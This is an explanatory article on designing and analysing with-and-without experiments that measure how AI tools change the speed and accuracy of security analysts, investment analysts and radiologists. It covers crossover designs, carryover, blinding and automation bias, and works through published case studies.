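# Measuring how AI assistance changes analysts' speed and accuracy

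## How a with-and-without comparison works

A with-and-without comparison is an experiment that measures how an AI tool affects skilled work by having the same people do some cases with the tool and some without it. Researchers have run these experiments with radiologists, security analysts, benefits adjudicators, software developers, investment analysts and legal reviewers. They usually want to know how much faster the work goes and whether the decisions stay as good. Many of these studies are small and short, and the participants can nearly always tell whether they have the tool.

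A security analyst, for example, works through a queue of alerts while being timed. For each alert, the analyst reads the logs and records whether the alert is malicious or benign. This recorded decision is the *determination*. The *processing time* is the number of minutes the analyst actively works on the alert. It excludes the time the alert sat in the queue and, unless a study states otherwise, any time the analyst spent waiting for the machine.

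Excluding the time spent waiting for the AI can matter. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) had 24 participants sort security warnings in a Java application into real problems and false alarms, using two versions of an AI explainer. They generated every explanation beforehand, so nobody waited for one. Their measure therefore covered only reading and deciding, not the delay a working analyst would face.

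Scoring the decisions requires a *reference standard*, an independently established correct answer for each case. Johnson and colleagues had one because their application was training material whose weaknesses teachers had already catalogued. A researcher without a reference standard can still count *matched determinations*, cases on which the assisted and unassisted decisions agree, but both decisions can be wrong. An analyst who agrees with the tool may have checked its output and found it sound, or may have accepted it without enough checking, a tendency called *automation bias*.

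### Each worker as their own control

A *within-subject study* measures each analyst both with and without the tool and calculates the difference for each person. A slow analyst is slow in both conditions, so the subtraction removes that slowness from the comparison. If a study instead gives the tool to one group and withholds it from another, chance differences between the groups can hide the tool's effect. For example, if one analyst needs 25 minutes for a typical case and another needs 55, a 10-minute saving can be hard to detect because the result depends on who was assigned to which group.

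The gain from comparing each person with himself or herself can be large. *Cross-over trials*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, describes a trial in which twelve patients took both the heart drug pronethalol and a placebo. The P value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing) is 0.006 when the analysis pairs each patient's two results and 0.4 when it doesn't.

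How much a study gains from measuring everyone twice depends on how consistent people are. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, express this consistency as *r*, the correlation between a person's two measurements. By their formulas, if a study with separate groups needs *n* people in each group, one that measures everyone in both conditions, with half starting in each, needs about *n*(1 − *r*)/2 people in each half. Separate groups need 64 people each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). If *r* is zero, measuring everyone twice reduces this to 32 people in each half, because each person supplies two measurements. If *r* is 0.7, a value that earlier researchers had reported for repeated tests, the study needs about 10 in each half.

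Kitchenham and colleagues then looked at 35 real experiments in software engineering and found a typical *r* of only 0.2 to 0.3. At 0.25, a study needs 24 people, not 10. A planner who assumes that fast workers stay fast could therefore recruit fewer than half the people needed. The low values may come from too little training or overly simple tasks. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend training participants more intensively and tracking their improvement before the formal test. Professionals on their usual casework may well be more consistent, but a pilot would be needed to confirm this.

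One drawback of this design is that each analyst has to work through two sets of cases, and the comparison is lost for anyone who leaves halfway. The analysis must also pair each analyst's results with AI to the same analyst's results without it, which researchers often fail to do. Vegas, Apa and Juristo, in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2016), searched 930 papers from leading software engineering journals and conferences and examined 38 that reported experiments of this type. In 11 of them, the researchers had used statistical tests meant for unrelated groups. The largest drawback is that one condition has to come first.

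### Two orders, in minutes

Suppose every analyst works unaided in the morning and with the AI in the afternoon. By the afternoon, they have had a morning's practice and may be tired. Practice and fatigue are *period effects*, changes over the course of the study that affect both conditions alike. With this schedule, nobody can separate them from the effect of the AI.

The remedy is a *crossover*, a within-subject study in which workers switch conditions at a set point, with *counterbalancing*, which means that each condition comes first equally often. Half the analysts start unaided and half start with the AI. In an invented example that shows why this works, an unaided case takes 40 minutes, the AI saves 10, and practice saves 4 in the second period.

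| Order | First period | Second period | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first | 40 (unaided) | 26 (with AI) | 14 |
| AI first | 30 (with AI) | 36 (unaided) | 6 |
| Average of the two orders | | | 10 |

Practice distorts the measured saving in both orders. Analysts who worked unaided first were more practiced by the time they used the AI, so their measured saving is 4 minutes too large. For those who started with the AI, practice sped up the unaided cases instead, making the saving 4 minutes too small. Averaging the two groups cancels these errors and gives the true saving of 10 minutes.

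The average must give the two orders equal weight. If eight analysts start unaided and four start with the AI, a plain average over all twelve is 11.3 minutes, because it still includes some of the practice effect. Averaging within each order first, and then across the two orders, removes the practice effect and gives 10 minutes.

Practice may also shorten times by a proportion rather than a fixed number of minutes. If it cuts second-period times by a tenth, the unaided-first analysts go from 40 minutes to 27 and the AI-first analysts from 30 to 36. The average saving is then 9.5 minutes, midway between the true savings of 10 minutes in the first period and 9 in the second. Ratios are simpler here because the AI cuts the time by a quarter in either period, and the geometric mean of 27/40 and 30/36 is exactly 0.75. Johnson and colleagues reported their times as a ratio of this kind.

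Their data also suggest how large practice effects can be. Participants took a median of 5.1 minutes over the first warning in a block, then 3.7, 2.5 and 1.2 minutes over the next three. Some of that fall is due to selection, since only the quicker participants reached the later warnings within the fifteen minutes. Even so, it is much larger than the difference between the two tools' averages, which were 5.1 and 4.7 minutes.

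Researchers need to balance the cases as well as the order of the conditions. An analyst who sees the same case twice may remember it, so researchers often use different cases in the two conditions, but one set may be harder than the other. Johnson and colleagues split their warnings into two sets matched in advance on type and complexity, and still saw accuracy of 0.41 on one set and 0.64 on the other. Accuracy differed much less between the two tools (0.46 and 0.53). They used four groups so that each tool was paired with each set in each period. If they had used each tool with only one set, the difference between the sets would have looked like a difference between the tools.

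### When the first condition leaves a trace

Counterbalancing removes effects that are the same in both conditions, but it removes *carryover*, an effect of the first condition that persists into the second, only if the carryover is the same in both orders. In the invented example, the analysts who started with the AI might come to rely on it and then take 4 minutes longer without it than they otherwise would have.

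| Order | First period | Second period | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first | 40 (unaided) | 26 (with AI) | 14 |
| AI first | 30 (with AI) | 40 (unaided) | 10 |
| Average of the two orders | | | 12 |

The AI still saves 10 minutes, but the study reports 12. The 2-minute error is half the carryover because the carryover affected only half the analysts.

The general formula takes three lines. Let *s* be the true saving and *p* the gain from practice. Let *a* be the minutes that starting with the AI adds to later unaided work, and *u* the minutes that starting unaided adds to later work with the AI. Then:

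- saving for the unaided-first analysts = *s* + *p* − *u*
- saving for the AI-first analysts = *s* − *p* + *a*
- average of the two = *s* + (*a* − *u*)/2

The practice effect cancels out, leaving half the difference between the two carryovers, *a* and *u*. If these are equal, there is no bias, a point that Penn State's *15.2*, a page from an online statistics course, makes about drug trials. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, reach the same result another way. They prove that the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from analysing each period separately. In the example, the first period, which is free of carryover, gives 40 − 30 = 10, and the second, which is not, gives 40 − 26 = 14. The pooled estimate is halfway between them, at 12.

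The bias can go in either direction. An analyst who has watched the AI lay out a case in a sensible sequence may copy that sequence when later working without the AI, and so finish faster. If this saves 4 minutes, *a* is −4 and the study reports 8 minutes instead of the true 10.

The two orders can agree on the saving and both be wrong. With a carryover of 8 minutes, the AI-first analysts would need 44 minutes unaided and would show a saving of 14 minutes, the same as the other order, and both figures would be off by 4 minutes.

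The standard protection against carryover in drug trials is a *washout*, a gap between conditions that lets the effects of the first one fade. Penn State gives five half-lives of the drug as a typical length, but skills have no known half-life. Vegas and colleagues argue that washout cannot neutralise carryover in software engineering, because people do not unlearn a technique on request. A programmer who has just written tests before code may keep thinking about tests after being told to stop. Mood carries over too, so someone who struggled with an unfamiliar programming language in the first session may still feel bad about the whole experiment in the second. Both examples apply easily to an analyst who has just gained or lost an AI tool.

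Vegas and colleagues examined 38 papers and found none that dealt with carryover in the design or the analysis. In the two that mentioned it, the researchers confused it with learning or fatigue.

### Why testing for carryover settles little

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure for checking the data for carryover and correcting the result, and it was standard advice for years. The researcher first tests whether carryover differs between the orders. If the test detects no difference, the researcher analyses both periods as usual. If it detects a difference, the researcher discards the second period and compares the two groups on the first alone.

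The test adds up each analyst's two times and compares the totals between the two orders. In the example, both orders total 66 minutes without carryover (40 + 26 and 30 + 36). With carryover, the AI-first total rises to 70, and the 4-minute gap is the carryover. However, this comparison is between different people, and adding an analyst's two times counts that analyst's general speed twice instead of cancelling it, as subtracting one time from the other would.

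In another invented example, a study has ten analysts in each order, times that vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and a correlation of 0.7 between each person's two times. The standard error is about 1.7 minutes for the saving and about 8.2 minutes for the carryover. A test at the 10 per cent level would detect a real carryover of 4 minutes roughly 14 times in 100, and would give a positive result 10 times in 100 if there were no carryover. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the study would need about 260 analysts in each order. The test also gets weaker as the correlation between each person's two times rises, which is when a crossover most improves the precision of the estimated saving.

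As a check, Ho and Min suggest comparing the first-period estimate of the saving with the second-period estimate. In this design, that is the same comparison rearranged (14 − 10 is again 4), so it has the same weakness. Ho and Min acknowledge that the two estimates can differ by chance and can agree because errors offset each other.

The second stage of Grizzle's procedure makes things worse. Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that confidence intervals from the full procedure contain the true value far less often than they should. Suppose the AI has no effect and no carryover, but the slower analysts happen to land in the AI-first group. Their total times are high, so the test indicates carryover. The researcher then discards the second period and compares first-period times, where the same slow analysts make the AI look harmful. The test therefore leads to the first-period comparison in the samples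 where that comparison is most misleading. The statistician Stephen Senn (2022) showed this again with a simulation in *Viewpoint*, because he was still seeing the procedure used more than thirty years after Freeman's paper.

Johnson and colleagues could have made this mistake in an earlier study. Twenty people judged whether security warnings were real, once with explanations from an AI prototype and once with a conventional tool, Qodana. The ten who began with the prototype classified 52% of the warnings correctly with it and 56% with Qodana. The ten who began with Qodana classified 30% correctly with the prototype and 24% with Qodana. The first period alone would suggest that the AI more than doubled accuracy, from 24% to 52%. The second period alone would suggest that the AI reduced accuracy, from 56% to 30%. Comparing each person's two results shows much smaller differences. On average,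 accuracy with the prototype was 4 percentage points lower in the first group and 6 points higher in the second.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the gap between the groups to the order in which people used the tools. They may be right, but a different ten people were assigned to each order, and one group may have been better at the task. Vegas and colleagues explain that a two-order crossover can't settle the question, because carryover, a lasting difference between the groups, and a change in the tool's effect from one period to the next all produce the same pattern in the data.

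The last of these deserves attention in studies of AI because a tool's effect may well change with use. Part of the effect may be a *novelty effect*, a change in behaviour that fades as the tool becomes familiar. Employers want to know the *stabilised gain*, the saving that remains once the difference between conditions has stopped rising or falling. Suppose the unaided-first analysts take 40 minutes and then 30, and the AI-first analysts take 30 and then 36. Two explanations fit these times equally well. The AI may save 10 minutes in the first period and only 6 in the second, when analysts have had practice, in which case the study's average of 8 is a fair summary. Or the AI may always save 10 minutes, but a spell of unaided work leaves people 4 minutes slower when they start using it, in which case 8 is too low.

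Vegas and colleagues cite D'Angelo's analysis of 324 two-order medical trials, which tested for carryover at the 10 per cent level on two outcomes. Chance alone would produce about 32 positive results for each outcome, and D'Angelo found 37 for one and 34 for the other, so carryover seems to have been rare. This is a reason to trust crossovers in which the treatment's effects wear off, but it is little help when an analyst has learned something from the first condition.

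The study's design can protect better against carryover. Ho and Min discuss randomising the condition afresh in each period, so that some people stay in the same condition throughout. In the invented example, analysts who worked unaided twice would take 36 minutes the second time, compared with 40 for the AI-first analysts. This still compares different people, so it needs many analysts. Another option, from *Extension of Grizzle’s Classic Crossover Design*, is to add a third period that repeats one of the conditions. Suppose each group stays in its second condition for one more period, and practice saves one further minute. The unaided-first analysts go from 26 minutes to 25, while the AI-first analysts go from 40 to 35 because the carryover has also worn off. The difference between the two drops is 4 minutes, and each drop comes from comparing people with themselves. This method only works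 if the carryover wears off. If the AI has permanently changed the analysts' habits, the AI-first group's time also drops by only one minute, and the comparison doesn't reveal the carryover.

If carryover seems likely and lasting, separate groups are safer, though they require more people. Otherwise, researchers can at least use the formula to state the uncertainty that carryover adds. If they think the two carryovers could differ by up to 4 minutes in either direction, they should add 2 minutes of uncertainty on each side of the estimated saving, on top of the ordinary sampling error.

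### Blinding the worker and blinding the grader

A study is *unblinded* when its workers, or the people who grade their work, know which condition a case was done in. Workers' knowledge and graders' knowledge need separate treatment because a researcher can usually address only one of them.

Analysts can hardly avoid knowing which condition they are in. In a drug trial the placebo looks like the drug, but an analyst can see an AI summary on the screen and may work harder, or less carefully, because of it. Johnson and colleagues could reduce this problem by naming their two tools SAFE-Blue and SAFE-Red, which did not reveal which one was new, because both conditions included an AI explainer. When the comparison is between a tool and no tool, neutral names cannot hide which condition is which. Counterbalancing does not help either, since analysts know their condition in both orders.

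Graders don't need to be told how an analyst produced a determination, because they see the finished determination and its written reasons, usually after the event. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, two coders rated participants' proposed fixes without knowing who had proposed them or with which tool. On the 20 items they both rated after agreeing on their final rules, they gave the same rating 80 per cent of the time.

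There is evidence that hiding the condition from markers is worthwhile. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked students and professionals to choose the better of two repairs to vulnerable code. They then told the participants that one repair came from a person and the other from an AI, although AI models had written both, and let them choose again. Participants switched in 17.2 per cent of cases when told that their chosen repair was the AI's, against 6.5 per cent when told that it was the human's. The 14 professionals in the analysis switched equally often either way, but that was 2 cases out of 28 under each label, far too few to show that experience protects against this bias. The participants were choosing between repairs, not marking against a reference standard. A strict marking scheme would leave less room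 for prejudice, though how much less is unclear, and hiding the condition takes very little effort.

Keeping graders blind to which reports were AI-assisted takes some care, because those reports may share a layout or stock phrases that graders soon learn to recognise. Researchers can copy every determination into the same template and remove references to the tool. At the end, they can ask the graders to guess which determinations were made with AI. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the graders were not blind.

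## Two analysts and twenty investment applications

When a start-up applies to a venture capital fund, an analyst first decides whether the application deserves a closer look. At Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager, an analyst doing this by hand reads the company's pitch deck, looks the company up on the official register, searches for its founders and competitors, and writes a summary. The firm also uses DealsFlow, an AI tool that does much of the reading and searching. A language model rates the company in six categories and cites its sources. The analyst then checks and corrects the resulting report and completes an assessment.

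Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, timed two analysts on 20 new applications. Each analyst triaged all 20, ten by hand and ten with the DealsFlow tool. When one analyst triaged an application by hand, the other used the tool, so neither triaged the same application twice.

| | By hand | With DealsFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Ten applications | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
| The other ten | Analyst 2 | Analyst 1 |

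Both workflows cover the same 20 applications, so neither has an easier set. A long or confusing pitch deck slows down whoever reads it, but subtracting the assisted time from the manual time for the same application removes much of that effect.

But each subtraction also compares two different people. Suppose analyst 1 takes 10 minutes longer than analyst 2 on every application, with or without the tool. The saving would look 10 minutes too large on the first ten applications, where analyst 1 worked by hand, and 10 minutes too small on the other ten. These errors would cancel in the average over all 20.

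Tang and Carson call this counterbalancing, but they balanced the analysts across the applications, not the order of the two workflows. They do not report which workflow came first or how long the study lasted. If both analysts did their manual applications first, practice would have inflated the time saving.

### Analyst time, machine time and elapsed time

Tang and Carson separated *machine time*, when DealsFlow runs unattended, from *analyst time*, which is the processing time defined earlier. They also logged four parts of the analyst time spent with the tool.

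| Activity | Mean minutes per application |
|---|---|
| Triage by hand | 44.69 |
| DealsFlow running unattended | 6.13 |
| Reading the report | 4.63 |
| Verifying its sources | 7.04 |
| Correcting errors | 2.41 |
| Completing the assessment | 4.77 |
| Total analyst time with DealsFlow | 18.85 |

DealsFlow saved an average of 25.84 minutes of analyst time per application (95% confidence interval: 22.99 to 28.86 minutes), or 57.8% of the manual time. Analysts spent 9.45 minutes, half of the assisted time, on verification and correction. If Tang and Carson had left out those two activities, the saving would have appeared to be 79%. They did not break down the manual time in the same way, so it is unclear which parts of the work DealsFlow shortened.

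*Elapsed time* runs from the start of the machine's work to the finished assessment. If the analyst opens each report as soon as it is ready, elapsed time is 6.13 + 18.85 = 24.98 minutes, and the saving falls to 44.1%.

The relevant figure for an employer depends on whether the analyst waits while DealsFlow prepares each report. In a seven-hour day, an analyst working at these speeds could triage about 9 applications by hand, about 17 with DealsFlow if they wait for each report, and about 22 if the reports are ready in advance. Analysts can upload up to ten pitch decks at once, so they have little reason to wait.

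Elapsed time alone doesn't show how long the user worked and how long the machine ran. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026), which tests an AI assistant for analysing crystals with neutrons, reports the two separately. Total time fell from 435 minutes to 86.5 with one of the two language models tested. User time is harder to measure when people do other work while they wait. Some software developers told METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that they had trouble reporting their time because they often worked on something unrelated while an AI agent ran.

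The company applying for money waits longer than the triage takes, because its application also spends time in a queue. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* makes this point about radiology, where the total wait also depends on a scan's place in the worklist and how soon a doctor opens it. If an application sits in an inbox for three days, cutting 20 minutes from the triage makes little difference to the company.

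### What two analysts can show

The balanced allocation removes each analyst's general speed from the average, but not their individual response to the tool. The published averages fit two analysts who each save about 26 minutes, but they fit about as well if analyst 1 goes from 52 minutes to 17 (saving 35) and analyst 2 from 37 to 21 (saving 16). Tang and Carson do not give separate times for the two analysts. Separate times would help only a little, because each analyst's manual and assisted times come from different applications, so an apparent difference between the analysts could come from one set of ten being harder.

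The 25.84 minutes is therefore the average of two analysts' individual time savings. DealsFlow may save a typical analyst about as much, or these two may benefit from it more than most would. The data are consistent with both possibilities.

An AI tool can speed up some people much more than others. In *Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression*, two readers measured tumours on brain scans with and without the same tool. With it, one reader's median time fell 66%, from 489 seconds to 168, and the other's fell 37%, from 504 to 317. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, one of the six readers cut their median time from 9 seconds to 3, while another's rose from 2.1 to 2.2.

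Tang and Carson calculated the confidence interval for DealsFlow by repeatedly drawing 20 applications at random from their 20, allowing repeats, and working out the average saving each time. The interval shows how much the result might change with other applications, but not with analysts other than these two.

An interval meant to cover other analysts would be much wider. Suppose one analyst saved 22 minutes on average and the other 30. A standard 95% interval calculated from those two averages runs from −25 to 77 minutes, because two people give almost no information about how much analysts in general differ. Timing the same pair on 200 more applications would narrow the published interval but barely change this one.

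Radiology researchers have long dealt with this problem, because their studies often have many scans and few readers. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, to draw conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they advise limiting conclusions to the readers in the study, which they still consider a useful first step. By that standard, Tang and Carson have good evidence of a large time saving for two particular people. They describe their study as a small timing comparison, not a controlled trial.

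The two analysts were also not independent. They worked with the fund manager, which co-owns the DealsFlow code, and the study was unblinded, so wanting the tool to succeed could have affected their speed.

### What happened to the decisions

Each application received one assessment by hand and one with DealsFlow, but Tang and Carson did not compare the analysts' conclusions, so it is unknown whether the tool changed which companies they would have taken further. A comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because two analysts can disagree about a company even without AI.

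The two analysts checked 240 claims in the AI's reports against their cited sources and found 84.2% fully supported. They made 29 corrections across 14 of the 20 reports, mostly toning down overstated claims or removing unsupported ones. They also found nine important issues missing from the reports. Two unsupported statements remained after correction.

These figures explain why verification took so long, but they do not show whether the assisted assessments were better or worse than the manual ones. The manual summaries did not go through the same check and may have contained just as many errors. The raters were not blind either, since each had used DealsFlow on half the applications whose reports they rated. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) says a fuller comparison would need a blind audit of the finished work from both conditions, with the difference in defect rates reported alongside the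 time saved.

### Three other ways to divide the work

In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) used more people and fewer cases per person. Thirteen clinical research coordinators copied details from the written plans of medical trials into spreadsheets. Each coordinator did one plan from scratch and a different one with a spreadsheet that an AI system had already filled in, in random order. Each coordinator's result therefore reflects any difference in difficulty between the two plans as well as the tool's effect, but the spread across 13 people gives some idea of how other coordinators would fare. Their median self-reported time fell from 150 minutes to 90, or 40%, while the mean fell from 167.67 to 120.67, or 28%. Babaeipour and colleagues emphasise the fall in the median, but an employer's saving in total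 hours depends on the mean.

Accuracy in the same experiment averaged about 73 out of 100 with the AI and 63 without. Half of that gap came from one category, the definitions and reporting rules for adverse events. The scoring may also have favoured the AI. One AI model graded the answers against a reference that another model compiled from one human and two AI versions, and people reviewed only a small part of it. Babaeipour and colleagues tested the difference in accuracy with a method meant for unrelated groups, the same mistake that Vegas and colleagues found in software engineering.

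In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) had 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classify four network security alerts in each of three conditions. People saw all the data about an alert, saw only the data an AI assistant had picked out, or could switch between the two. Seven people began with all the data and six with the AI's selection. Everyone did the switching condition last, on the same four alerts.

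| Condition | Mean seconds per alert | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 187 | 65.4% |
| AI's selection only | 142 | 86.5% |
| Switching allowed (always last) | 183 | 65.4% |

The first two rows compare conditions in a small, nearly balanced crossover. Each percentage rests on 52 decisions, and 7 of the 11 additional correct answers came from false alarms, which nobody had classified correctly with all the data. Participants saw AI-generated explanations in both conditions, so the comparison is not a clean test of working without AI. The last row is much harder to interpret. People may have done worse because the two views confused them, because they were tired near the end of a 90-to-120-minute session, or because those four alerts were harder. Singh and colleagues put this condition last so that nobody would know about the switching option beforehand, and they acknowledge that its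 position could have affected the results. Testing it on a separate group would have kept the option secret without always putting the condition last, but would have required more people.

Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) had three financial analysts at the US Federal Reserve answer questions about European banks from thousands of pages of public documents. Their paper, *Efficacy of AI RAG tools for complex information extraction and data annotation*, appeared in a Bank for International Settlements volume in July 2026. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the analysts either to search for the answer by hand or to rely on an AI tool's first response. At least two weeks later, the analysts returned to the AI questions and could ask the tool further questions or open the documents themselves. The random assignment spread practice evenly over the first two conditions. The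 third condition always came later, on questions the analysts had already seen, so memory and practice may have improved its results.

Mean time per question was 4.0 minutes by hand, 0.3 with the AI's first response and 1.2 in the later, interactive condition. The 0.3 must be a mistake, because Botti and colleagues recorded anything under a minute as 0.5. The three analysts' separate averages imply about 0.6, so the saving was roughly 85%, not the reported 90%. The analysts' answers matched those of an earlier research team, which had used several rounds of review, in 52.9%, 58.9% and 65.9% of cases respectively.

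These averages combine three very different people.

| Analyst | Minutes by hand | Minutes, interactive AI | Agreement by hand | Agreement, interactive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 1.0 | 48.6% | 60.3% |
| B | 3.9 | 1.8 | 33.3% | 75.0% |
| C | 1.9 | 1.2 | 72.9% | 66.7% |

Analyst B, who knew most about AI tools, more than doubled the rate of agreement. Analyst C, who knew most about banking and least about AI, was the fastest and most accurate by hand. With AI, Analyst C saved the least time and became slightly less accurate. These differences show how much an average can depend on who takes part, but three people are too few to establish that expertise caused them.

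Botti and colleagues presented early results in February 2025, when only A and B had taken part. In those results, agreement rose from 43.9% by hand to 61.3% with the AI, a gain of 17 percentage points. In the final results, which include C, the gain from the AI's first response is 6 points. Most of the drop is due to C, since A and B alone still gain about 15 points in the final data.

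## Radiologists who read the same scans twice

Radiologists who test AI tools often have each *reader*, their term for a person who interprets scans, examine the same scans once with the AI and once without it, whereas Tang and Carson's two analysts never triaged the same application twice. Radiology journals have published experiments with repeated readings for decades, so the strengths and weaknesses of this approach are fairly well known.

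### Same cases or different cases

Reading the same scan twice removes the scan's difficulty from the comparison, just as measuring one person twice removes that person's general speed. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist reads 20 scans with an AI tool and 20 without it. Reading times vary with a standard deviation of 60 seconds between scans, because some are harder than others, and 30 seconds between readings of the same scan. If the radiologist reads the same 20 scans in both conditions, the standard error of the time saving is about 9.5 seconds. With different scans it is about 21 seconds, and the radiologist would need to read 100 scans in each condition to reduce it to 9.5.

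Rotating the cases between readers, as Tang and Carson did with their two analysts, removes some of this noise from the group's average, but each reader's saving is still noisy.

When cases are repeated, a reader who remembers a scan will probably be quicker and more accurate the second time. Counterbalancing cancels this general benefit because each condition comes second equally often, but it doesn't cancel the effect of remembering what the AI pointed out. A radiologist who saw the AI mark a small aneurysm in March may look straight at that artery in April, when reading without the AI. This makes the unaided reading look better than it should, so the AI looks less useful than it is. This is a form of unequal carryover, and giving readers new cases prevents it.

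### Nine radiologists and twenty brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read all 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart (45 days on average).

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| One set of scans | With AI | Without AI |
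| The other set | Without AI | With AI |

Both conditions appear in both sessions, so the effect of practice should largely cancel. Kim and colleagues do not report whether all nine readers started with the same set. If all nine did, the effect of practice would cancel less completely for the scans the AI got wrong, because one set had four of these and the other had six.

On ten of the scans, the AI had mistakenly marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in an artery, as an aneurysm. The researchers had not planted these errors. Two senior neuroradiologists supplied the reference standard. The readers knew whether they had the AI, but not how the study was designed or how many of the AI's findings were false. To build trust, Kim and colleagues showed them five practice scans on which the AI was right. They also told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

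| Readers (three in each group) | Mean seconds per scan, without → with AI | Aneurysms found | Specificity | Follow-ups recommended for false AI findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 228 → 164 | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% | 10 → 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 157 → 126 | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% | 11 → 12 |
| Very experienced | 154 → 118 | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% | 11 → 9 |
| All nine | 179 → 136 | 88% → 97% | 79% → 79% | 32 → 43 |

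*Specificity* is roughly the share of patients without an aneurysm whom the readers correctly cleared.

All three groups read faster with the AI. The inexperienced readers, who were residents with at most a year in neuroradiology, saved the most time (28%) and found every aneurysm. But they also believed more of the AI's false findings. They rated 19 of 30 harmless features as certainly not an aneurysm without the AI, but only 7 with it. They also recommended follow-up more than twice as often with the AI, nearly always another MRI scan. The very experienced readers rated 19 of the features as certainly not an aneurysm both with and without the AI.

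From reading times alone, the AI would have seemed to help the inexperienced readers most. Overall specificity was 79% in both conditions, which hid a fall from 81% to 66% in one group and a rise in the other two. That fall could be chance (p = 0.20), but there is much stronger evidence of a change in how inexperienced readers rated the false findings (p = 0.002). Even that p-value is probably too small, because Kim and colleagues treated each pair of ratings as separate evidence when all the pairs came from three people.

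The time savings may not apply to ordinary work, because the AI had marked something on all 20 scans. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients had an aneurysm, an AI of typical accuracy would raise a false alarm on about 16% of scans. By the same figures, about 82% of scans would have no mark, and the study has no data on how long readers take to read those.

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm either. Many of the readers assumed the software would miss very little, and some warned that it encourages complacency. If readers save time by skimming arteries the AI hasn't marked, the loss of accuracy would appear only on scans where the AI had missed something. The experienced readers may also be less resistant to false findings in practice. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they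 doubted it.

### Sixty-one readers and no stopwatch

*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design on a much larger scale. Sixty-one readers from 17 countries looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans from 360 men. Reading every scan twice would have meant 720 readings per person, so the researchers divided the readers and scans into six groups, and each person read 60 scans twice. In the first phase, readers had the AI for half of their scans, in alternating blocks. Four weeks later, they read the same 60 scans in a new order, this time with the AI for the other half.

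The AI improved accuracy modestly. Readers detected 96.8% of the cancers with it and 94.3% without it, and specificity rose from 46.7% to 50.1%. Twilt and colleagues mainly measured the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen patient with cancer than to a randomly chosen patient without it. This rose from 88.2% to 91.6%. The confidence interval for the gain, 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, accounts for differences between readers as well as between scans, so it is better evidence about radiologists in general than the p-values from the aneurysm study are.

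In Twilt and colleagues' study, less expert readers gained more than experts (5.3 points on the main measure, against 1.8), and their specificity also rose, whereas the specificity of Kim and colleagues' inexperienced readers fell. The choice of scans probably explains much of this difference. Kim and colleagues chose scans so that the AI was wrong on half of them, while Twilt and colleagues sampled theirs at random from a collection on which the AI was already known to do well. The AI in Twilt and colleagues' study scored 94.7% on the main measure on its own, higher than the readers scored with its help.

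Each reader saw each scan twice, so Twilt and colleagues could also count how many decisions changed. Readers gave a different score in 1,195 of 3,660 pairs of readings (33%). With the AI, the result went from negative to positive in 278 pairs and from positive to negative in 330. Either kind of change would probably have affected whether the patient had a biopsy. The distribution of scores hardly changed, because the changes largely offset each other.

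Some of these scores would have changed without any AI, since radiologists do not always agree with their own earlier readings. Twilt and colleagues had no group that read the scans twice unaided, so they cannot separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency. They also did not assess efficiency, so their study, the largest of these, provides no evidence about speed.

### How long readers remember a scan

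Radiology studies commonly use a washout of four weeks between readings, but the length varies widely. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 experiments from two leading radiology journals and found 68 in which memory could have biased the results. The median gap was 14 days among the experiments that reported whether they used one. Haygood and colleagues recommend seven weeks because an earlier experiment had found no conscious memory of images after 50 days. Only 7 of the 68 experiments reported a gap that long. A later systematic review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found gaps ranging from one week to six months.

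*Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* by Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) examines how much radiologists remember over a much shorter gap. In the first phase, each radiologist filled in a diagnostic report on ten chest X-rays, without knowing that a memory test would follow. At least a day later, the same radiologist saw 12 X-rays, six from patients in the first phase and six from new patients. The researchers asked whether the radiologist remembered each patient and, if so, the patient's made-up name or position in the first series. They did not ask for a diagnosis in this phase.

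The 33 radiologists with complete data said they remembered 50% of the repeated patients after a median gap of about 35 hours. They also said they remembered 20% of the new patients, so part of that 50% must be false familiarity. Radiologists therefore seem to remember X-rays after a day or two, but only weakly.

The second phase took a median of 3.1 minutes, compared with 14.5 for the first. Radiologists didn't diagnose anything in the second phase, so the difference does not show that they read a familiar X-ray faster.

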